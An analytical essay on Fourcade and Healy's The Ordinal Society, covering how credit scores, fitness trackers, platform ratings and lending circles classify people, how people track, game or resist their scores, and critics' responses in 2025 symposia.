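# How People Manage, Game and Resist Their Data Scores, According to The Ordinal Society

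## What the book says about being scored, and why people take part

*The Ordinal Society* (2024) is a work of social theory by the sociologists Marion Fourcade of the University of California, Berkeley, and Kieran Healy of Duke University. They argue that over the past fifty years firms and governments have come to record, classify and score much of what people do, and that measurement now both organizes social life and justifies its results. They call such a society "ordinal", a word that refers to rank order. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Healy granted that ranking people is not new, but said that computers can now measure ordinary conversations, journeys and purchases in fine detail, often as they happen. Fourcade and Healy call the resulting spread of ranking "ordinalization", in which judgments of "more or less" increasingly replace judgments of "what kind".

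Many of the book's ideas come from two earlier articles, one on credit scoring (2013) and one on what markets "see" when they look at people (2017). Fourcade and Healy defended and clarified these ideas in 2025, when the Socio-Economic Review and the Journal of Cultural Economy both ran symposia on the book. *Ordinal Exchanges* (Healy 2025) lists the critics who took part. The grouping of people's responses to their scores into tracking, gaming and refusing is for convenience and isn't Fourcade and Healy's own. None of the book's seven chapter titles, from "The Box of Delights" to "Ordinal Citizenship", names a response.

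### From a free service to a price

Being scored often starts with something free and pleasant. Search engines, maps and social networks charge most users nothing. Fourcade and Healy call this exchange the Maussian bargain, after Marcel Mauss, the French anthropologist who studied gift-giving. Gifts make people feel they should give something back. Fourcade observes in *The Imperfect Promise of The Gift* that people take offense when nobody returns their invitation and do not ask where the feeling comes from. Online, people give back information about themselves. Céleste Bonnamy, reviewing the book in Œconomia in 2025, gives the example of a fitness app whose user gets a free training programme while the company gets a record of how long and how hard the user trains each day. Carroll told Healy that he had turned off his YouTube search history and was now seeing dreadful advertisements. Healy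 replied that this was the bargain at work, because a user who gives the system nothing gets nothing tailored in return.

People leave traces when they use the service. Healy distinguishes this from a camera filming a street, because the socializing itself now happens inside systems that log it. Some traces are deliberate, such as ratings, comments and lists of friends, while others are by-products. For example, Fourcade and Healy (2017) mention in *Seeing like a market* that Amazon can tell from its Kindle readers how much of Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* people get through, which one estimate put at 2.4 percent on average. Firms gather such records before they know what to do with them because they assume the data will eventually be valuable.

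An organization can rebuild a version of a person from the traces they leave. The Ordinal Society, following the historian Dan Bouk, calls this version a data double. Older statistics located someone in a distribution, such as at a percentile on an intelligence test, whereas a data double is a particular set of records about one individual. Different organizations can score it in different ways for their own ends, and they use it to make decisions about somebody they will never meet.

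The US credit score, Fourcade and Healy's standard example, shows the remaining steps most clearly. Here the data double is a credit file. Loan officers once judged applicants face to face, by demeanor and local gossip as well as money. In the 1970s federal law barred lenders from considering race, sex or marital status, and the government endorsed scores based on each person's own borrowing and repayment as the neutral alternative. Credit bureaus could match records from many banks to one person by using Social Security numbers, which the government had introduced to track earnings. *Classification situations* (Fourcade and Healy, 2013) reports that the scoring company FICO claimed its scores played a part in ninety percent of US lending decisions.

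A score matters because lenders use it to decide which kind of loan a person can get (a home equity loan or a payday loan, which is a small, expensive advance on wages), how large the loan is and what it costs. The Ordinal Society uses the term "classification situation" for a position that scoring assigns to a person and that shapes the prices, offers and chances they get. The term adapts Max Weber's idea that people belong to the same class when they share the same chances in a market. Weber's classes rested on the property and skills people brought to the market. Fourcade and Healy add that firms inside the market now do the classifying, and that the positions they create can affect a person's life much as class does.

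In 2013 Fourcade and Healy distinguished sorting at the boundary, where a bank accepts or rejects a customer, from sorting within the market, where nearly everyone gets in but on different terms. American lending had moved a long way toward the second kind. Between 1989 and 2007, the share of households in the bottom fifth of incomes with a transaction account rose from 56 to 75 percent. Payday loans require a bank account, and the number of payday storefronts grew from about 2,000 in 1996 to 23,600 in 2007, with annualized interest typically above 400 percent. Storefronts had already declined by 2013 as states cracked down and lending moved online. But Healy described the same pattern to Carroll a decade later, saying that the systems incorporate people and then stratify them.

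A lender can still value a customer with a bad score, and may value them more because of it. Fourcade and Healy quote The Banker, a British trade magazine, advising banks to stop courting accountants and civil servants, who are reliable but "earn the bank peanuts", and to look for customers they used to turn away. They also wrote in 2017 that companies may pay a lot for lists of people with gambling problems. A person's rank is therefore separate from how much profit a firm can make from them, and the potential profit often decides which offers they receive.

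The authors call people who fall below even this the lumpenscoretariat, a pun on lumpenproletariat, Marx's word for the lowest stratum of the poor. In the 2013 article, the word covers people who have no score because they do not use mainstream credit, and people whose score is so low that it only excludes them. Most of them are poor. The 2017 article describes the most vulnerable among them as living almost entirely on cash, with too little to interest even predatory lenders.

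Employers and landlords also consult credit records. Fourcade and Healy call such uses outside the credit market "off-label," a phrase they borrow from the sociologist Akos Rona-Tas. These uses can make a poor record worse, because an applicant who loses a job offer over it will find the next bill harder to pay. People also mistake the score for a judgment of character, because it appears to record only a person's own behavior.

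It is unclear how far the argument generalizes from credit. The United States is an extreme case, with about 5.2 credit cards per adult in the 2013 article's figures against 0.17 in France, and many countries with stronger welfare states have no private credit bureaus at all. In the 2025 symposium, Greta Krippner, a sociologist at the University of Michigan, raised a different problem. She pointed out that insurers talk a great deal about pricing each customer by behavior but still set most prices by group, using gender, age and marital status. Fourcade and Healy replied in *Keeping score* (2025) that the law lets insurers keep their old categories, that the industry is catching up fast, and that a set of groups with prices attached differs little from a set of individual scores. That last argument preserves the concept but makes it less precise, because if any category with a price counts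 as ordinal, it is hard to say which markets are not. The reply also doesn't refute Krippner's narrower point that scoring has stalled in places where its promoters expected it to succeed.

### Eigencapital, and whether there is one big score

Each market that sorts people creates its own classification situations. In 2017 Fourcade and Healy proposed two terms for what a person carries from one market to another, übercapital and eigencapital. The book uses eigencapital, which means the advantage or disadvantage a person gets from how digital records and scores place them.

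"Eigen" comes from linear algebra. An analyst might start with a table that has a row for each person and a column for each thing measured, such as late payments, miles driven, hours worked or online contacts. Some columns rise and fall together, so people differ mostly along a few directions. To find these directions, the analyst computes the columns' covariance matrix *C* and looks for vectors *v* that satisfy *Cv* = λ*v*, which means that multiplying *v* by *C* only scales it by λ. These vectors are called eigenvectors, and each λ, called an eigenvalue, measures the variation along its vector's direction. A person's position along the few eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues can then roughly stand in for the whole row.

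Related mathematics ranks the members of a network. In PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine, a web page scores highly when high-scoring pages link to it. The list of scores is an eigenvector of a suitably weighted table of links. Salomé Viljoen's review essay in the Michigan Law Review, *Every Relevant Detail*, quotes the book's description of status as "the high regard of highly regarded others" (p. 268).

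The "capital" in "eigencapital" comes from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued that taste, manners and connections work rather like money: people accumulate them, often from their families, and draw advantages from them. Good data similarly brings people better prices, quicker service and easier passage through automated checks. Bourdieu thought cultural capital was hard to measure, whereas eigencapital consists of measurements. *Keeping score* argues that this makes eigencapital easier to convert into money.

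Nitsan Chorev, a sociologist at Brown University, wanted to hear more about such conversions, for instance how an influencer's popularity turns into income. Her main objection, in *The digitalizing process* (Chorev, 2025), concerned eigencapital, which she took to be a single, all-inclusive ranking that does not exist yet but is coming. She asked who would have any reason to build it. A credit card company and a university want to know different things about a person, she argued, so each would do better with a measure designed for its own purpose, and the detailed data that the book describes makes such measures easier to produce. She saw little evidence of movement toward one ranking outside China. Bonnamy also read eigencapital as a composite score.

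The authors replied that they had never claimed that everyone would end up with a single score. They noted that several credit scores compete in the United States and that China has several social credit systems. One credit score represents a person's eigencapital about as poorly as one diploma represents their cultural capital.

Fourcade and Healy are right about what their texts say. Their 2017 article says that eigencapital "does not boil down to a single measure", and Viljoen quotes page 117 of the book to the same effect. The mathematical metaphor also fits, since a table of data normally has several eigenvectors. But Chorev's reading has a basis in the texts too. The 2017 article says eigencapital exists mostly in potential, and would come closer to reality if tracking, scoring and intervention fused into a more encompassing system. Krippner quotes a playful line from page 129 of the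 book about one score that will bind them all. Chorev's question about incentives still applies to that forecast, and the reply does not really answer it. In practice, anyone trying to improve their position faces many scores, whose owners want different things.

### Delight first

Fourcade and Healy begin with the pleasure people take in new technology, whereas many critics of the industry begin with surveillance or manipulation. Healy told Carroll that as a social science student he downloaded pictures of Mars from a computer in Pasadena, though he had no use for them, because it was possible. A decade later the marvel was a phone that showed a map of wherever its owner stood, and after that a phone that could summon a car. Fourcade and Healy acknowledge that companies took some data covertly, but hold that people gave much of it "freely and even eagerly".

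In Fourcade and Healy's account, early web enthusiasts imagined a population of homesteaders, each running their own site. Most people wanted to be with others online without having to run a site, so they moved to services that handled the upkeep, even though this meant giving up data and control. Viljoen, drawing on pages 18 and 19, welcomes this as a correction to the hope that decentralizing the web would be enough to fix it. Users also changed the services they joined. A passage from page 60, reproduced on the website A Working Library, describes enthusiastic users "overflowing" an application and pushing it toward purposes its makers had not planned. An account in which companies simply imposed the system on everyone leaves this out and makes people's attachment to the system harder to explain. *Tales of light and darkness*, Fourcade and Healy's other 2025 reply, says in its abstract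 that people often find these systems irresistible in use, and gives this as one reason why collective resistance is difficult.

However, delight explains participation in credit scoring rather badly. Lenders report on their customers to credit bureaus, and people put up with it because they need a loan, a phone contract or a flat. Healy allowed for this when he told Carroll that people accept data collection, with varying degrees of willingness, as a condition of taking part in society. Trading data for free services and undergoing credit checks can both add to a person's data double, but people do them for different reasons.

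Chorev reads the book as saying that people who use free services want privacy but give it up because they want participation more, and participation requires visibility. She objects that this treats the choice as weighing benefits against drawbacks, when people do not fully know the drawbacks, partly because companies mislead and manipulate them. She also thinks the account is too forgiving of the industry, because it accepts that a person who shares data with some must share it with everyone.

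*Keeping score* repeats that people took up the technology voluntarily and for their own social ends, but it does not discuss what they knew. This omission matters because the Maussian bargain comes close to supporting her point. The bargain works as a gift only as long as nobody tells users what they owe in return, and in Bonnamy's fitness example the return gift stays hidden. Someone may enjoy a free map without having agreed to anything an insurer later infers from their journeys. Enjoyment is good evidence of why people use a service, but it does little to show that they accept the classification that follows.

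Chorev adds that rules on data differ between countries, so the link between sharing data and being ranked is less inevitable than the book suggests. Fourcade and Healy are closer to this view than they seem. Their reply traces the bargain to a point in the web's history when companies chose advertising as their main source of revenue and venture capital paid for the free services, and they say plainly that it could have gone differently.

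## How people track themselves and tend their digital records

Many people respond to measurement by joining in, counting their own steps, checking their own credit scores and keeping their online profiles in order. In 2017 Fourcade and Healy explained how this self-monitoring takes on a moral tone. An organization starts with a record that the person may never look at, and a company turns it into a number the person can see. People feel responsible for a number they can see, so they feel they should improve it. Other people, and often the person too, then judge the person's character by the result.

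### From a step count to a verdict

A fitness tracker can complete this sequence in a day. A Fitbit wristband records movement automatically, and an app turns the movement into a daily step count that the wearer can compare with yesterday's or with other people's. Krippner's examples of rankings people now take for granted include being ahead of friends and family in steps and having a place on the leaderboard of the language app Duolingo. Fourcade and Healy call the tracker "benevolent surveillance" because a low number prompts wearers to watch themselves more closely and try harder.

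The verdict carries weight because the count seems accurate. Healy pointed out to Carroll that people asked how far they walked may guess badly or flatter themselves, whereas a watch measures the distance. A category based on measured behavior therefore looks like something the person earned. People feel virtuous when they are in a good category and get the blame when they are in a poor one.

A credit check follows the same steps, except that the lender starts the record instead of the borrower. The resulting score implies that people should borrow but pay on time, and American schools teach this rule directly. *Ordinal citizenship* (Fourcade, 2021) reports that by February 2020, 45 US states had put personal finance into their curriculum standards, and financial literacy programs were teaching children how to build "good credit". In the 2017 article, Fourcade and Healy describe how nervous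 customers at a car dealer or appliance store are while the seller runs the check. They think the customers are nervous about more than the loan, because people who assume that behavior comes from choices will feel that a low score exposes their character.

That reasoning is weak because it assumes that behavior reflects choice. One person may miss a payment through bad luck, and another may have a clean record because a parent paid the bill, but a credit file shows only whether the payments were made. Healy told Carroll that a person's background and constraints all pass through a "behavioral channel" and come out looking like decisions. Fortunate people mistakenly take credit for their advantages, including, he joked, their "excellent choice of parents". In his newsletter Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell, a friend of both authors, quotes the book's similar observation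 that for people who are "well classified", what is convenient also feels "somehow morally correct".

Fourcade's 2021 article, a lecture on how scoring is changing citizenship, gives another reason to distrust the moral reading of scores. Because scores serve the companies that design them, she writes, people can move up or down when a company changes its rules. Someone whose score drops this way may look for a fault in their conduct that isn't there.

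The two examples are less alike than the 2017 article makes them seem. People with a step counter know what raises the number and can take the band off. People applying for a loan often know neither which score the lender will use nor how to change it, and they can't get the loan without the check. Their instruction is vaguer, although their score has much greater consequences. Fourcade and Healy were also describing how people feel without having asked them. They followed their account of the moral economy of scores with "Or so we claim", and they listed people's experience of being sorted as one of the questions that still needed research.

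### An experiment with bonuses

Fourcade cites *How the Reification of Merit Breeds Inequality*, by the sociologists Accominotti and Tadmon (2020), as evidence that formal measures make unequal positions seem deserved. They use "reification" to mean making merit, which is usually messy and many-sided, look like a clear-cut property that a person has. They had 2,844 participants read the annual performance reviews of three employees and divide a year-end bonus among them. Some participants read only written evaluations, while others read the same evaluations with a rating attached. A further version also showed the employee's performance as a numerical score.

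Although the employees' performance was identical in every version, adding a rating widened the gap between the top and bottom performers' bonuses by 20 percent, and presenting performance as a number widened it by another 10 percent. A $100 gap with written reviews alone would have grown to $120 with a rating and to about $130 with a score.

Accominotti and Tadmon propose two reasons. A crisp measure makes the evaluation seem more authoritative, and it makes people more willing to accept that employees can be ranked at all. To test the first, they compared participants who tend to trust evaluation systems with those who tend to doubt them. To test the second, they compared male employees with female ones. Earlier research had found that people are more likely to see men as either brilliant or hopeless, so a measure that encourages ranking should have a larger effect on a group of men, and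 it did.

Some of the wider gap may simply reflect better information rather than a changed attitude to merit, because participants can learn from a rating which parts of a long review the employer thought important. This explains the difference between men and women less well, since a rating should clarify a woman's review as much as a man's.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than the one Fourcade draws from it. It shows how onlookers divide money when given a measure of merit, but not whether an employee with a low rating comes to believe that the low bonus was fair, which is the part of the 2017 account that concerns self-tracking. Participants were also dividing a performance bonus, which is meant to reward the better performer, whereas a landlord who reads a credit score isn't trying to reward performance.

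Later research is consistent with this. Accominotti and Sauder (2026) survey the field for the Annual Review of Sociology in *The Making of Meritocratic Status Orders*. They conclude that ranking people by merit tends to present differences in advantage as differences in worth, teaches observers to see quality as higher or lower, and can widen gaps in rewards when the ranking is steeply hierarchical. Accominotti worked on both the experiment and the survey, so the two are not fully independent.

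### Staying visible, verified and consistent

People also look after the records that others see, largely by staying active. Fourcade notes that TaskRabbit, which matches customers with people who do odd jobs, favors workers who complete many tasks over those who merely do their tasks well. Social media companies give little prominence to people who seldom post or comment, so their friends may stop seeing them there. Uber warned passengers on its website that their own ratings might fall if they never rated their drivers. Even a careful person who rarely uses a credit card can get a low score. In each case the company wants a steady supply of data as well as good conduct.

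Companies also want to know whose data it is. Fourcade and Healy observed in 2017 that an online account may be tied to no identifying information, to an email address, or to a name, phone number, credit card and government ID. Each extra identifier makes it easier to match the account with records held elsewhere. Shopping sites were already pressing visitors to sign in through their social media accounts. Customers who comply benefit too, because a verified person with a good record can win a stranger's trust almost anywhere. Fourcade and Healy compare this to the privilege once enjoyed by gentlemen who traveled abroad with a letter of introduction.

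Automated checks can inconvenience people who depart from their recorded habits, even when nobody intends to discourage them. Fraud systems, for example, compare each purchase with a model of where a customer shops and what they usually buy, so an unusual purchase can look like theft. The 2017 article describes how Fourcade's credit card failed when she tried to buy gas in a poor neighborhood of Oakland, California, then worked a few minutes later in Berkeley, where she teaches. The clerk in Oakland blamed his station's location, but he was guessing, and this is only one anecdote.

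In *Authenticate Thyself*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, Fourcade and Healy (2025) trace these pressures to a conflict between authenticity and authentication. Authenticity is the romantic ideal of being true to oneself. Authentication is an organization's procedure for checking that people are who they say they are. In a passage Healy (2025) posted on his website, the essay describes systems that authenticate much of what people do as they do it, then store it, score it and use the result to steer behavior. The same systems are supposed to judge individuals by their distinctive qualities rather than by the group they belong to. People therefore pursue personal autonomy on platforms they depend on to recognize them. An independent musician, for instance, may have no ties to a record company and still lose an audience when a platform locks the account.

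The book's sixth chapter, "The Road to Selfdom", extends this to the identities people claim. Fourcade and Healy write that aspects of experience, especially of oppression, become identities to be "expressed, settled upon, and flagged" (p. 217, quoted by Chorev). Speaking as a member of a precisely defined category gives a person some authority and keeps outsiders from speaking on the subject. They expect the resulting groups to be very small and broader solidarity to weaken.

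Chorev doubts that declaring a narrow identity keeps people from acting together. She writes that Black Lives Matter began with the identity and experiences of African Americans but still welcomed people who did not share them, and that the Palestinian solidarity movement includes Jewish activists. Her cases are good evidence that a narrow identity need not prevent joint action, but weaker evidence against the claim that people feel obliged to declare one.

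### Turning a good record into money or a college place

Influencers make a living from their online following, so tending their digital records is a job. Chorev complained that the book mentions them only once, although they are an excellent example of a new kind of capital. Besides income, she wanted to know what offline advantages, if any, help someone go viral. She was especially interested in cases where something worthless offline becomes valuable online.

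In their reply to the symposium, Fourcade and Healy extended their point that eigencapital already consists of measurements to online influence. The platform produces follower counts and viewing figures, and the people involved use them while they work. An advertiser can offer a price per thousand viewers without judging the influencer's taste. Researchers can therefore study something like an exchange rate between attention and money. This explains why the conversion is easy to calculate, but it doesn't explain who gets a good rate or answer Chorev's question about who goes viral in the first place.

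The reply also gives an example from college admissions, where the record concerns character directly. Fourcade and Healy report that in spring 2025, eight leading US colleges announced that they would look for evidence of civility in students' applications. The evidence would come from online portfolios on Schoolhouse.world, a peer-tutoring platform where students debate controversial topics and their peers score their civility. Fourcade and Healy were responding to Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra, a sociologist at the University of California San Diego, who had asked how the experience of being ranked varies between social groups. They replied that poor people who rely on public benefits are more exposed to intrusive and punitive monitoring by the state, whereas people ranked at the top have a different experience.

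The students could gain an advantage in admission, which the headline of the Education Week article that Fourcade and Healy cite calls a "leg up". Unlike a credit file, the portfolio is a record that applicants build on purpose to impress colleges. It also has other teenagers score a quality that teachers once described in reference letters. A student who listens patiently because a college may read the record could earn the same marks as one who always does. The announcement shows that selective colleges were willing to consider such a record, but not how much weight they give it or whether it has helped anyone get in.

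### Trackers, insurance and self-knowledge

Self-tracking ought to pay most directly in insurance. Car insurers once asked a few questions about age, sex and home address. A telematic device, which records how someone brakes and takes corners, lets insurers price the driving itself. Health insurers can likewise base premiums on steps, sleep and heart rate. Healy told Carroll that if insurers carried this to its limit, they would stop spreading risk across a pool of customers. Car insurance would then resemble American dental insurance, which he described as prepaying for something the company knows will happen.

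Krippner draws on a series of studies of car and health insurance to object that insurers still price mostly by group. In one of them, François and Voldoire call telematics in the 2010s "the revolution that did not happen". Krippner says the main obstacle is that scores for individual behavior fit badly with prices based on groups. She concedes that insurance may be an unusual case, because insurers have cultural as well as technical reasons for keeping their categories.

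Fourcade and Healy answer that the industry is catching up fast, relying on a 2024 article by Laurence Barry. Neither they nor Krippner give figures for how many customers have accepted a tracker, so the exchange doesn't show how quickly the industry is changing. Fourcade and Healy also argue that priced groups and individual scores amount to much the same thing. That may be true for an insurer's finances, but the two are very different for a customer. A young man can brake more gently to improve a driving score, but he can't change his age. Prices based on age give him no reason to monitor himself and no grounds for pride or shame. Where insurers still price by group, the sequence that Fourcade and Healy described in 2017 therefore can't begin, because customers have no individual score.

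Pressure to track exercise can also come from employers, insurers and local government. Fourcade noted in 2021 that Fitbit had released a model available only to employees and members of health insurance plans. She also mentions a 2013 report in which Westminster council in London and a think tank proposed using smartcards to link claimants' housing and council benefits to their gym visits. The proposal would have made support conditional on exercise for people who had little choice but to agree.

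Krippner also thinks that measurement can do people some good. She places a 2016 article on wearable technology by the anthropologist Natasha Schüll among accounts that describe self-tracking as both a risk of control and a chance for self-knowledge. Fourcade cites Schüll's work from the same year for the risk that feedback is used to nudge people toward what institutions want, and doubts that people who manage themselves by numbers will ever see themselves clearly, because the data and the rules keep changing.

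Both can be right about different numbers. Someone whose step counter shows that they hardly walk on office days has learned something true and can act on it, whether or not an insurer ever sees the figure. People learn much less from a composite score, because they usually can't trace it back to anything they did. Fourcade and Healy allow for this difference in their reply, where they argue that scoring can liberate or constrain, depending on how people design a system and what they use it for.

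Self-tracking may also be less widespread than American examples suggest. Pardo-Guerra points out that Mexico and Brazil use Facebook more per head than the United States does, and that credit scores matter there too. But he says neither country has a direct equivalent of Credit Karma, whose tools let people follow their own credit. He asks whether middle-class Mexicans and Brazilians come to "inhabit" their data doubles as Americans do. Fourcade and Healy agree that attitudes to ranking differ between countries, and add that smartphones have made ranking possible in other ways, notably through politics and the delivery of public benefits.

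## How people try to raise or game their scores

Shweta Kohli had always paid her own way, and she got through San Francisco State University on a full scholarship and a 40-hour-a-week job as a waitress. When she applied for a credit card after graduating, the issuer turned her down because she had no credit history, as Cohen reported in *In lending circles, a roundabout way to a higher credit score* (2014). Kohli resembles the careful spender in Fourcade's 2021 article, who scores low for not borrowing. Card companies prefer customers who have long credit histories and use several kinds of credit heavily, and they have no record by which to judge someone who has never owed anything. The Boston Fed article *Social Lending* (Reyes and López, 2016) cites an estimate that 26 million American adults had no credit record in 2010 and another 19 million had a record that lenders could not score.

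### A lending circle, step by step

Kohli joined a lending circle, a very old arrangement in which a few people pay the same sum into a pot every month and take turns receiving the whole pot. Mexicans call it a tanda, Jamaicans a partner and Koreans a kye. Members keep paying after their turn mainly because they would lose their reputation, and perhaps their friends, if they stopped. Credit bureaus normally have no record of these payments, but in 2008 Mission Asset Fund, a nonprofit in San Francisco's Mission District, began running circles whose payments are reported to them.

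*Meet People Where They Are* (Akana 2020) describes how the circles work. Applicants provide identification and proof of income, complete at least five online lessons about money, and meet the other members to agree on the amount and the order of payouts. In 2018 the average circle had nine members who each paid $109 a month, so every month one of them received $981. The fund collects the payments automatically and charges no interest. It reports to the credit bureaus that each member has a $981 installment loan with nine monthly payments of $109. Even the member who draws the pot last, and so has been saving rather than borrowing, ends up with a loan on file, which is the whole reason a careful person like Kohli joins.

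Reyes and López compared 209 people who had completed their first circle with 138 similar people who had not joined one. Over about ten months, the share of participants with no score fell from 29 to 9 percent, compared with 31 to 27 percent in the comparison group. Among people who already had a score, participants' average rose 19 points, from 614 to 633, while the comparison group's fell 16 points, from 684 to 668. These participants also cut their debts by an average of $2,483, while debts in the comparison group grew by $2,772. Reyes and López report an average gain of 168 points for all participants, but they count people without a score as having started from zero.

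The 19 points should also be treated with caution, because people were not assigned to the circles at random and the study left out anyone who started a circle and dropped out. The participants also started 70 points lower, so they had more room to rise. For people who began with a score above 620, Reyes and López found no significant difference between the groups. The result for people with no score is more convincing, because a circle gives them the record of loan payments that their files lack.

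There is less evidence that a new score then leads to better terms. The evaluation tracked scores and debts but not interest rates. The fund told Akana that 8 percent of clients took out a mortgage or car loan during their first circle, but some of them might have done so anyway. Akana also tells the story of Alicia, who was selling 100 tamales a week door to door. She joined a circle in 2010, later got larger business loans from ordinary lenders, and in 2016 opened a factory that was soon making 40,000 tamales a month. Her case shows that a client can move from a circle to ordinary loans, though few are likely to get as far as she did.

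### Paying for a record

Credit builder loans serve the same purpose with even less lending. One Midwestern credit union put $600 of its own money into a locked account, and the borrower paid in about $54 a month for a year. After each payment, the credit union released $50 into the borrower's savings account. Over the year, the borrower paid about $48 in interest for a record of having repaid a loan.

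The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, funded a randomized test of this loan with 1,531 of the credit union's members. One group could open the loan immediately, while the other had to take online lessons first, which put many off. According to the CFPB's *Targeting credit builder loans* (2020), the loan made people without existing debts 24 percent more likely to have a score, but slightly lowered the scores of people who already had debts. Of everyone who opened the loan, 39 percent paid late at least once. *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* (Burke, Jamison and colleagues, 2022) reports no average effect on scores because the gains and losses canceled out. It traces the losses to people who fell behind on loans they already had. A tactic that suits Kohli can therefore harm someone who is already repaying several debts.

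In 2017 Fourcade and Healy grouped lending circles with credit seminars and financial self-help, as ways of preparing people to meet the system's expectations instead of challenging it. They called the politics of eigencapital until then "rather tame". People who use these methods accept that a lender should judge them by their file, and they try to improve it. The fund's aims support this reading, since it caps its loans at $2,500 and wants its clients to become good customers of ordinary banks. Joining also creates a new risk, because a member who stops paying now has a default on record, whereas in an ordinary tanda the damage would stay among friends and neighbors.

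But Fourcade and Healy also describe the lending circles as "designed to trick" the FICO score, which is unfair because the members really do make the payments that appear in their files. The fund reports a kind of reliability that credit bureaus used to miss, and this slightly changes what the system counts. It also worked with California legislators on a 2014 law that exempts nonprofits from licensing when they offer small interest-free loans. Fitting people to the system and changing it are less separate here than the 2017 article suggests.

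### When people aim at the measure

Sociologists call it "reactivity" when people change their behavior because they are being measured. One of the book's examples, which Viljoen discusses in *Every Relevant Detail*, is the U.S. News and World Report ranking of US law schools. Administrators initially liked the ranking because it made their own sense of status visible and apparently objective. Their schools then competed on whatever the ranking counted, even as they complained that it left out much of what makes a good legal education.

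The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated Goodhart's law for monetary policy, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put it in general terms: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A measure usually stands in for something harder to observe. If people can raise the measure without improving the thing behind it, the measure becomes a less reliable guide to that thing. Some sellers on Amazon, for instance, pay customers for good reviews, which raises a product's rating without improving the product.

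Reactivity doesn't always have this result. Borrowers who start paying their bills on time to raise their scores have changed in the way lenders want, and their scores still predict repayment. An earlier version of the credit builder study, also called *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, reports that the loan left the predictive power of credit scores intact and made credit histories more precise. This is probably because the tactic requires a year of real payments, which people in financial trouble find hard to keep up, whereas a seller can buy fake reviews in an afternoon. How much a measure loses accuracy when people aim at it therefore depends largely on how easily they can fake what it is supposed to show.

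### Hidden and changing rules

Fourcade argued in 2021 that people are "poorly equipped to game" the systems that score them. One difficulty is the number of inputs. Organizations can combine location data, photographs, court records, shopping and web browsing. Fourcade cites CreditVidya, an Indian start-up that used browsing histories to score people with no history of repaying loans. Machine-learning models find their own patterns in this material, often in ways their designers can't explain. According to the book, such a model may weigh and combine "hundreds or thousands of features" (quoted in Bloch-Wehba's 2026 review for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend recent work), so even a person who obtained the full list would not know which features to work on.

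Fourcade suggests that companies may change their rules to get around Goodhart's law, since people can't aim for long at a target that keeps moving. She also allows that the changes may be part of a struggle between a company and the people it ranks. Either way, someone who has worked out what raises a score may find that it no longer does.

Her account fits newer kinds of scoring better than it fits American credit scores. The basic advice for raising a credit score is public enough for schools to teach, and it has been stable for years. Lending circles depend on this, since a nonprofit could hardly build a program around a formula that nobody understood.

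In a footnote, Fourcade draws the stronger conclusion from this secrecy that scoring was never really about merit, because otherwise the rules would be clear and people could follow them. This goes too far, because secrecy can protect a measure of merit. Teachers keep exam questions secret so that marks reflect what students know and not what they found out beforehand. The better complaint is that teachers hand out a syllabus and explain a bad mark, while many scoring companies do neither.

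One freelance platform hid its rating rules to stop workers from gaming them. Hatim Rahman, a management scholar at Northwestern University, studied the platform's workers and summarized the results in a post for the Marxist Sociology Blog, *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021). Workers gamed the platform's original five-star rating so successfully that nearly all of them had close to a perfect score. Neither clients nor the platform's matching software could distinguish good freelancers from bad ones any longer. The company then introduced a new rating without revealing how it worked.

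Some workers saw their score rise at the end of a project, while others saw it drop although they could not think of anything that had gone wrong. The highest-rated freelancers were as puzzled as everyone else. One compared the rating to a grade in a class "based on criteria you didn't know about". Workers who thought they had worked out the formula could not confirm it, because it had changed or seemed to work differently for a colleague. The platform offered no appeal. Rahman's 2019 dissertation, *Invisible cages*, uses the term "superstitious reactivity" for the way people kept adjusting their behavior without being able to verify whether it helped.

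Workers' reactions depended on how much they relied on the platform for income and whether their scores had fallen. Those who relied on it heavily and whose scores fell tried to persuade clients to deal with them outside the platform, although the company could suspend their accounts for it. Workers who relied on it less looked for jobs elsewhere, but no other platform gave them the same access to clients. Both reactions hurt the company, which earns nothing from deals outside the platform and risks losing its user base when freelancers leave.

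Rahman's 2024 book, *Inside the Invisible Cage*, draws on 118 interviews and participant observation, according to a review by Katalinić (2025). It concerns skilled freelancers, who can take a client's email address and leave, which a tenant or a borrower can't do with a credit bureau. The study supports Fourcade's main point, since even experienced and highly motivated people failed to game a hidden rating. It also shows, as her article does not, that the same people had easily gamed the old rating, and that some of them tried to get away from the score once they could no longer game it.

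Job applicants are in a weaker position, because they may meet a system only once and never learn why they failed. Grenier and Chart (2024) studied online discussions of automated video interviews, including 132 Reddit posts that mention HireVue, a company that sells them. They describe a parallel economy in which applicants and recruitment experts trade "dubious information" in the hope of gaining some control over automated screening. This looks much like Rahman's superstitious reactivity, except that here people share their superstitions. However, 109 of the 132 posts came from "recruitinghell", a forum where people complain about recruitment, so applicants who were content with the process, or who ignored the tips, are probably missing.

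Hidden rules also make it hard to tell a justified complaint from an excuse. Viljoen mentions social media users who believe a platform has "shadowbanned" them, meaning it has secretly reduced the reach of their posts. Some may be right, and others may just have written posts that few people wanted to read, but users usually can't find out which is true.

### Buying a place, or changing the rules

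Companies write the rules, and freelancers and job applicants have to accept them. The clearest case is TrueSkill, an example from the book that Viljoen discusses. Microsoft patented this rating method in the early 2000s for its Xbox games. It ranks players by their results against one another and matches them with opponents of similar ability. The designers decide what counts as winning, but players can move up only by playing better. Dating apps and taxi services use comparable methods to rank and match people, and they can also charge customers for better treatment.

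Migozzi (2025), who studies credit scoring and housing in South Africa, examines the growth of such charges in *From the subprime to the premium, from California to fascism?*, a review of the book. Migozzi contrasts "subprime" borrowers, whom lenders classify without asking and on grounds the borrowers can't see, with "premium" members, who sign up to be classified and hand over data and money for better content, discounts or service. Both groups pay extra, but borrowers feel their high interest rates as a penalty, while premium members tend to see their subscription fees as a choice and even a mark of distinction.

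Fourcade and Healy accepted the point in their 2025 reply to Migozzi and other reviewers. They wrote that the fiction of an open playing field tends to give way to an economy of premiums, in which users get the benefits they can afford, and they gave the subscription schedules of dating apps and chatbots as examples. But someone who pays to appear first on a dating app moves other users down the list, while someone who pays for a better chatbot gets a better tool without displacing anyone.

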